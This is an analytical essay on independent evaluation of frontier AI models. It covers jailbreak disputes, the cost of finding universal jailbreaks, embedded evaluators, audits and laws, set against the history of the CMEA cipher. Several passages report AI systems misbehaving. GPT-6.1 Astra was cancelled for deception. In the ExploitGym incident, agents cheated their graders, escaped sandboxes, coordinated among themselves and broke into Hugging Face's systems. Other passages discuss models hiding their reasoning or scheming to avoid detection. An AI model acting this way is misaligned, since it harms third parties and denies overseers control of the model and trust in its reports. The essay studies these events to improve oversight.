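Anthropic called this "routine defensive cybersecurity work" and a borderline case for the safeguards. It said it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass had let through only requests within that margin. In a later list of what the classifiers are for, Anthropic puts finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find in a low-risk category, but developing exploits in a high-risk category that Fable 5 is expected to block. Whether the demonstration belonged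 in the high-risk category depends on details of the code that the public has not seen.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks would settle the dispute in the company's favour. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, "Informational", however it scores on everything else. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but Anthropic published the draft after the dispute, so it had not committed to this standard before it knew the result.

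Another sentence in the 12 June statement is harder to reconcile with the system card. Anthropic wrote that the potential jailbreaks people had disclosed to it were either "entirely benign responses" or minor findings that gave no help specific to Mythos. Three days earlier, it had published the UK institute's finding that a jailbreak sometimes enabled several steps of malicious activity. The company could reply that these steps needed no Mythos-level skill, or that it was referring only to reports since the release. But it included neither qualification in the statement and didn't mention the institute's partial success.

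Anthropic also wrote that government, private and internal teams had attacked the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". The card gives durations for little more than 1,000 hours of outside work, nearly all of it in the public bounty on Opus 4.8. Internal teams may well account for the rest, but readers cannot check this. CyberScoop confused the two models when it reported that Fable 5 itself had been through 1,000 hours of testing.

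Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak is consistent with everything in the card. Anthropic repeated the claim on 30 June, after three weeks in which the model had been well known but mostly switched off. It added that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and Kessler said it assesses such risks for the department. If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the government's testers thought much better of the safeguards than the officials who spoke to the press did.

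### Safeguards that held, and what it costs to break them

A few weeks later, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published the best outside evidence in Anthropic's favour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models under the same conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other threats. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

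FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. An attack on Grok that worked in every area cost $58 to find, and one for cyber attacks alone cost $24.

These estimates are the closest thing AI safeguards have to a cipher's work factor. The $14,000 estimate is about 240 times the $58 one, or roughly 2^8, while CMEA fell short of the strength its key length implied by a factor of at least 2^32. The best safeguards are better than the worst, but many criminal groups and any government could afford $14,000.

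The true cost of jailbreaking the two stronger models could be far higher, because FAR.AI stopped without finding a jailbreak. It could also be lower for a skilled attacker, because the headline figures assume someone who makes little effort to learn from what works. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, and it warns that a good result does not certify a model as secure.

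Other evidence also suggests that attacks are getting harder. Anthropic's automated attacker completed a smaller share of its tasks against each newer model. These are Anthropic's own figures, but they compare models under the same attack. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports that GPT-5's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were stronger than those of OpenAI's earlier o3. FAR.AI's testers had helped OpenAI improve the safeguards.

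Progress is uneven, and a model can still look safe because it refuses direct requests for something harmful. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that this Chinese model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but up to 99.4% under attack.

FAR.AI found that every weakness in its July tests belonged to a known type of attack for which other developers already had a defence. The makers of the weaker models could therefore have found many of these flaws themselves by trying public attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had passed that test, so finding their remaining flaws would probably take new attacks, more skill or more time. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks expects the most determined attackers to have all of these. He told SC Media that he thinks of safeguards as "speed bumps rather than barricades",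 because they sit on top of the model and leave its dangerous abilities in place.

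## What tests inside a developer find that outsiders cannot

The testers who attacked Fable 5 and its rivals worked on models that companies had released or were about to release. The developer's own staff are usually the only people with evidence about models that stay inside the company, or about how training shaped a model's behaviour.

### What insiders have

Developers save many checkpoints while training a model, so their staff can look for when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Staff can read the tasks, the scores and the reasoning the model wrote during each attempt.

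Developers also know how they responded when something went wrong. If they notice a model reasoning about how to fool its grader, they can repair the grader and go back to an earlier checkpoint, or they can train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning until the bad reasoning disappears. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) warns that a developer who uses the second method often enough may in effect be training the model to hide its reasoning. Either method can produce a final model that looks clean, so someone who tests only that model can't tell which one the developer chose.

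Insiders can switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them, though developers sometimes give outsiders access to such versions too. Insiders can also read logs of how the model behaves when their colleagues use it for real work, and they have more time. Some outside evaluators have had more than 20 working days with a model before its release, but others have had less than a week or none.

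Testing can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to test models on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, partly because internal teams know their systems so well. This view suits its members, but a recent decision by OpenAI supports it.

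### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the plan because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

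The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Journal's report that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. Greater independence makes the faults more serious, because people have few chances to notice when a model working alone for hours has exceeded its instructions.

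This is probably the best recent evidence for internal evaluation. OpenAI's own tests found the problem before any customer used the model, and the company gave up a product launch because of it. The phone industry, by contrast, learned of CMEA's flaw after people had bought the phones.

But outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so they don't know how bad it was, or whether models that OpenAI had already released would have passed the same tests. OpenAI also made the decision two months after a serious incident, described below, which had led it to promise stricter requirements. It might not have made the same choice a year earlier. Cancelling a release protects customers but doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

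Inside access could also reveal subtler problems. Suppose a developer wants to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model might then keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them.

An outsider with access only to the finished model might see how rarely it mentioned shortcuts and rate it well. To recognise the accident, a tester would have to know where the penalty applied and compare what the model wrote with what it did. The developer's staff have the records to do this, but outsiders would not learn of the accident if the staff missed it or did not disclose it.

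### A warning that didn't stop a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said its standard tests had looked good and the few users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

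As with CMEA, someone inside had noticed the problem. Greg Rose could not publish his finding, but these testers reported theirs to people who could act on it. Those people trusted the measurements more. The measurements were a poor guide because none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases checked for flattery, and people may well like a model that flatters them. The testers already had the model, so more access would not have helped. The company needed a rule for what to do when experienced people are uneasy but the measurements look fine.

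### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much more serious case began with an internal evaluation in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which can take actions on a computer, and turned off some safeguards to see their full ability. It kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

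Many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They began looking for ways to cheat, escaped their isolation and found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. These agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

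Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its security system uses a language model to pick out important alerts, and several of these together revealed the attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

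OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that people and monitoring systems inside the company had picked up several earlier signs.

| Date (2026) | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Those later in charge of incident response did not grasp its significance |
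| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool, then responders | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring, then responders | A serious compromise of an internal service | OpenAI blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | The break-in | It removed the attackers and told the public |
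| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert | Unusual activity on its own network | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI admitted its involvement the next day |

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack, but it could not have identified an unreleased model from the more than 17,000 recorded events it had to study. OpenAI found the cause. It had access to the agents' reasoning, in which some of them acknowledged that they were attacking a third party, yet it took about nine days to connect its evaluation with the break-in. It made the connection only after an alert about an attack on its own systems.

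OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Like the testers of GPT-4o, the people who saw the first signs had the relevant information, but it did not change what the company did. Failing to act on information is a different weakness from having too little access, and a developer can have it however good its tests are.

OpenAI's records were very useful once it knew what to look for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which is strong evidence that hopeless tasks drove much of the behaviour. The company also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had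 both become more common as training went on, and that the training had rewarded the cheating.

No outsider could have done this with the finished model alone. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring before it searched, so finding the pattern in August does not mean the same staff would have found it in May.

Other developers have had similar trouble. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models reached the internet from badly configured tests and gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic did not notice these incidents at first. A Meta model reportedly did something similar in August.

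### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

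The second and third visits made a large difference. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a much broader one. To check the new set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. People who receive a developer's report usually cannot do this kind of check, because they never see the records the developer selected from.

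OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Several larger questions were outside the scope:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security damage had spread
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work

METR could not question the main model either. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using the model. METR estimated that a complete inquiry, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

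Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied but could not rule it out. Although the investigators were independent of OpenAI, they relied mainly on an OpenAI model, which may have shared blind spots with the models under investigation.

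### Why testing the finished model would have missed it

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It also argues that some of the worst risks appear while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Tests of the final checkpoint are even less informative when the model recognises that it is being tested.

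The facts support Apollo's argument. OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the attack, so outsiders would never have received a final version to test. They could test GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but it would probably have looked much safer in its normal form. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

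Suppose, for illustration, that a bare model misbehaves in one trial out of ten and the finished product in one out of 1,000. The chance that an outsider sees no misbehaviour in 200 trials of the product is

0.999^200 ≈ 82%

The outsider's report would be accurate about the product but cover almost none of the risk inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". That goes somewhat too far, since a released model can still help millions of people do damage, but the Hugging Face attack required no release.

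Apollo Research makes a more speculative argument about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers. Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to scheme and its reasoning is too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. A model might meet both conditions by the end of training but not halfway through, when it is clumsier or more open. Testing intermediate checkpoints could then catch scheming that is no longer detectable in the final model. Apollo is very uncertain about this and acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge. It also hopes to do this kind of testing itself, which gives it a stake in the conclusion.

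It is harder for Apollo to explain why OpenAI did not prevent the attack even though it had the earlier checkpoints, the logs and the reasoning. Apollo says the teams responsible for a model's behaviour are rushed and mostly investigate problems that make the product worse, such as cheating that interferes with training. If a model hides a fault well enough to remain useful, they have little commercial reason to look for it. Even if they looked carefully and found nothing, outsiders would have to take their word for it.

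### Embedded assessment

An embedded assessment is meant to give independent evaluators an insider's access, usually by bringing them into the company's offices. Charnock and colleagues note that nuclear power, banking and meat production have long had inspectors on site.

Evaluators working inside a developer can compare what the company tells them with what they see. They can also follow up on surprises, as METR did when it asked for more transcripts. Sensitive material can stay on the company's own computers, which may be safer than giving a remote evaluator access over the internet. Evaluators who already know the systems can start work quickly after an accident. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

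Embedded evaluators might also find weaknesses before they cause an accident, as METR did in its March 2026 pilot at Anthropic. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, announced in November, is larger, with six people working there for four months. Apollo will look for attempts to subvert safety controls and examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. But Mowshowitz points out that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged access equal to an employee's, and the November agreements fall short of that.

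The companies worry most that evaluators will learn trade secrets. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that fit in a few sentences. A company can keep bulk information on its own machines and limit what leaves them, but nobody can make an evaluator forget an idea. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They argue that with strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk in some respects than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

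Evaluators may also find things that embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits. As long as participation is voluntary, this risk penalises companies for letting evaluators in. Some of it is unavoidable, because an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would offer little reassurance. The work also takes up the company's staff time, and few organisations are qualified to do it, so evaluators working inside one company are unavailable to test another's models.

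The greater danger for the public may be that evaluators become too close to the companies that host them. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models for the analysis. It also wrote that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this worry had affected some of its decisions while drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to believe it. But anyone who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful, and people who spend months among a company's engineers may come to share their assumptions and so lose part of the value of an outside view.

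Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The alert of 27 June shows why the last condition matters. OpenAI's responders had already traced the activity to the right evaluation and seen the message board. An embedded evaluator who reached the same conclusion would have helped only by persuading someone to stop the run.

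## Forms of outside review and whether their findings are acted on

An outside evaluator who finds a flaw can protect people by getting the developer to fix it or by warning the public. Greg Rose could not warn the public about CMEA, and phones went on using the cipher. Whether an AI evaluator would do better depends on the terms of the review.

By late 2026 outsiders could examine AI models in six main ways. The table compares them on the four features of CMEA's closed review: a secret design, reviewers the owner chose, secret findings and an owner free to ignore criticism.

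| Form of review | What can reviewers see? | Who picks them? | Who controls publication? | Who can make the developer act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited testing before release | Usually just the model, sometimes without its safeguards | The developer | Often the developer, whose approval testers may need | Nobody, though bad results may delay a release |
| Embedded evaluators | Some internal models, records and staff | The developer | The evaluator writes the report, but the developer can ask for cuts | Nobody, though some evaluators can appeal to a board committee |
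| Compliance audits | Records showing whether the company followed the rules | The developer, which hires the auditor | The law, where one requires publication | The state, if the company broke the law |
| Government testing | Whatever the developer shares | The government | The government and the developer | The government, if it has legal powers and uses them |
| Bounties and public contests | Usually only the model's answers | The developer, or anyone who wants to enter | Usually the developer, which writes the rules | Nobody |
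| Uninvited research | What any user can see, or the whole model if the developer has published it | The researchers | The researchers, within the law | Nobody, though publication creates pressure |

Invited testing changes a closed review the least. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and check facts. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published reports after such a review, so the contracts don't prevent all publication.

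However, the contracts treated the output of any unreleased model as confidential. If a company cancels a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, testers under such a contract need the company's permission to tell the public what they found, which puts them in a position close to Rose's.

Outside testing is also a minority of what developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations tested models for several developers. If those organisations all miss the same kind of flaw, it may go undiscovered in several companies' models.

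Bounties bring in more people, but the developer decides what they should look for. Someone who enters a contest to extract answers to ten forbidden questions has little reason to report that the model lies to its users.

Uninvited researchers choose their own questions, but they may have little access to the model. They have more when the developer has published it for anyone to download, as many Chinese companies do. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its evaluations of several OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, but METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

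### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe, and a Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, says the experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for systemic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, a company may skip outside testing only if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Code's example of such an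 effort is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security rules. In return they get adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Many invited testers have had less access than this.

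The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can do this work and several companies may want them at once. The timing of assessments is another weakness. The Code requires a full risk assessment at least before a company puts a model on the market, but during development the company can rely on lighter tests that need not follow Appendix 3. OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a rule tied to release might not have brought in evaluators beforehand.

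The governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Each large developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the section of the law that sets out its safety duties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

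According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a developer must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. The law also has rules on auditors' access and the publication of results. The state can impose civil penalties, but private citizens cannot sue under the law. It also exempts some information from public records requests.

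A compliance audit does not test safety. A phone could match all the industry's test data for CMEA and still use a broken cipher. Similarly, an auditor could truthfully report that a developer ran every test in its framework, even if the framework left out the test that mattered. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not check for flattery, so an audit of whether staff had run them would probably have found nothing wrong.

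Audits are better suited to catching a company that ignores its own rules. If a framework requires staff to stop an evaluation after a certain kind of alert, an auditor can compare the alerts with what the staff did. Because the Illinois law covers internal use, it could apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

The main federal commitment to audits is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point safety plan with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the approach as self-regulation. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other".

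The companies agreed on the first deadlines in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors would presumably check. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

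### Secret testing by the government

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the American government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the country now has licensing in practice. The Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

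The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework. Outsiders therefore have trouble judging what a model must do to pass or how hard the testers try to make it fail.

This repeats part of what happened in the 1990s, though the earlier government was more open in one respect. It kept Skipjack secret but named the outside reviewers and let them publish their conclusion and how they reached it. The public learns about American government tests of AI models largely from the developers, as with the praise for Anthropic's safeguards, and developers may prefer to mention favourable results.

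Secret requirements can also leave companies guessing what officials will accept, much as the phone industry's task force had to rely on its own understanding of the export rules. When Anthropic guessed wrong, it had 90 minutes to respond.

A government may also want to keep a flaw secret so that it can exploit it. The NSA had IBM keep differential cryptanalysis secret because the method worked against other countries' ciphers. An agency that found a reliable way past a foreign model's safeguards, or an unexpected hacking ability in an American model, might keep it secret for a similar reason. No public evidence shows that this has happened with AI.

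But the NSA designed Skipjack and then vouched for it, whereas today's government testers examine models that private companies built, so they have no design of their own to defend. The government's interests have also changed since the 1990s. Export rules then encouraged weaker phone ciphers, but in June officials complained that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak.

Secrecy also hides less than it did with CMEA, because outsiders can attack a model themselves once it is public. They can't do this with models that stay inside a company. A government test might be the only outside check on those models, and the public might never learn that it took place.

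### The evaluators' conditions and OpenAI's

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they supported letting independent evaluators work inside their firms. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the leaders of several groups that do such evaluations. Those leaders stand to gain if companies let evaluators in, though the conditions would also restrict whom they could work for.

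Four days later OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately. They would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. They would also attack the safeguards, using partial knowledge of how those safeguards work.

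The two documents are fairly close in substance, and OpenAI says that assessors should be able to reach their own conclusions. They differ most clearly on publication. OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix the problems found before publication and let them request redactions. The Forum also accepts redactions, but only through a time-limited process and only to protect a short list of interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property.

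The terms of OpenAI's first embedded assessments, announced in November, show how far the company went towards meeting the Forum's five conditions. Transluce, one of the four evaluators, published its terms in some detail.

| The Forum's condition | What OpenAI's evaluators got |
|---|---|
| Independence, with editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings | Transluce controls its report and takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends |
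| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to disagree in public | Four organisations, each with its own subject |
| Open methods and findings, and direct contact with the board | A board committee gets Transluce's unredacted report, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce can appeal to executives and the board committee, but lists no protection from retaliation among its terms |
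| The same access as highly privileged employees | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |

The second condition comes closest to being met. The most serious shortfall is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because an internal-only model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce finds something similar, the board committee will know but the public will not. That is still better than Rose's situation, if the committee acts.

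Transluce can also request more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused, so readers will know roughly what Transluce could not see. The two organizations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

OpenAI's record with its safety staff has made some people doubt its intentions. NPR reports that the company fired three safety employees, who later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise to evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise". Korbak may hold a grudge, but he knows better than most what investigators need. Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary.

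It is reasonable for a company to ask for time to fix a flaw before it is published, and this is normal in computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, generally gives them 90 days. The arrangement works because the company knows the flaw will become public at the deadline whether or not it has finished the fix. An AI developer can often block a particular jailbreak within days, but may need to train a new model to fix a tendency to deceive that comes from training. A single deadline for every kind of finding would therefore probably be too long for some or too short for others.

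### Criticisms of outside review

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* states one objection in its title. Evaluators can spend months inside a company and still learn little if nobody has said what they are testing or what result would count as a failure. OpenAI's own responders had excellent access in June 2026, yet they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's new principles partly address this objection by defining a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. An evaluator can check whether monitors catch 95% of a stated kind of attack, but can't refute a claim as vague as "Our monitors catch most serious misbehaviour".

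Outside review can also give a company undeserved credibility. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed scheme may protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers had a lot of discretion over whether the law applied to their tools, so a missing audit did not prove that an employer had broken it.

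AI companies could use a narrow audit much as Schneier's client could use the written analysis of his cipher, as something to show buyers. A firm that hires an auditor to check its paperwork can describe its models as independently audited, and few customers will read far enough to learn what the audit covered.

Evaluators' ties to the companies are another problem, and Axios has reported disagreement about them. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money or free use of its models, though some decline. The compensation never depends on the results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the visible funding for outside evaluation comes from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and that some of it comes from the developers being evaluated.

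Goodfire, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot, studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and he thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but the public learns less from it than it would from an independent review.

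Refusing all company money would not fully solve this. Evaluators would still need the company's permission to return, and a charity that funds most of the field could also influence it. Laws that guarantee access would help more than rules about payment alone, because an evaluator could then criticise a company without risking its access.

A deeper criticism is that testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. If a company may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, outsiders have to find the danger with the time and access they get, and any failure to find it counts in the company's favour. Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023) that companies should have to prove that their systems are not harmful.

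The CMEA case gives this argument some support, since the phone industry treated the cipher as adequate until somebody broke it. But nobody can prove that a model has no jailbreak, so a strict version of the rule would stop every release. A more workable version would require the developer to make a positive case for safety, let outsiders try to refute it, and have someone other than the developer decide whether it is good enough. OpenAI's safety cases supply the first part and its assessors supply some of the second, but the company still makes the decision itself.

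### Research without permission

The people who broke CMEA had no agreement with the phone industry. People who test AI models without an agreement with the developer take a legal risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation, and copyright law forbids getting around some technical protections. A company can also sue over a breach of its terms of service, which often ban attempts to bypass safeguards.

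The legal risk to outside researchers shrank somewhat in 2022, when the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and it is unclear how far the policy covers research into questions such as whether a model gives biased or dangerous advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for that kind of research, partly because it thought the main obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from copyright law.

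The most common obstacle for outside researchers is probably losing their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that the fear of suspension or a lawsuit discourages useful research. They asked companies to promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to close those people's accounts (a technical safe harbour). Some companies already protected people who looked for ordinary security flaws, but tests of how a model behaves often fell outside those policies.

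A safe harbour could also protect criminals, since someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent organisations such as universities could help decide who qualifies, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Either would also stop a developer from favouring friendly researchers. Some limits would still make sense for the most dangerous subjects, where a successful test produces something nobody should publish.

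A later paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at each company that accept reports about many kinds of flaw, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone it may affect. The shared system matters because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, much as IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis left the designers of FEAL unaware of the attack.

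A company that tries to suppress outside researchers' findings can lose in court. In 2008, NXP sued Radboud University to stop its researchers from publishing their analysis of the MIFARE Classic card. The researchers had warned the company and the Dutch government months earlier. The court in Arnhem refused to block the paper. It held that freedom of expression protected the publication of scientific research, and that any damage would come from the sale of a flawed chip and not from the article. The researchers presented the paper that October.

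An English court decided a similar dispute the other way in 2013. It granted Volkswagen an injunction against publishing a paper on the cipher in car immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key. Flavio Garcia, a co-author, had also worked on the MIFARE research. The judge was concerned about car theft and about how the researchers had obtained the algorithm. The paper came out two years later, after the parties agreed to remove one sentence. The MIFARE ruling is encouraging for researchers, but they cannot count on the same result elsewhere.

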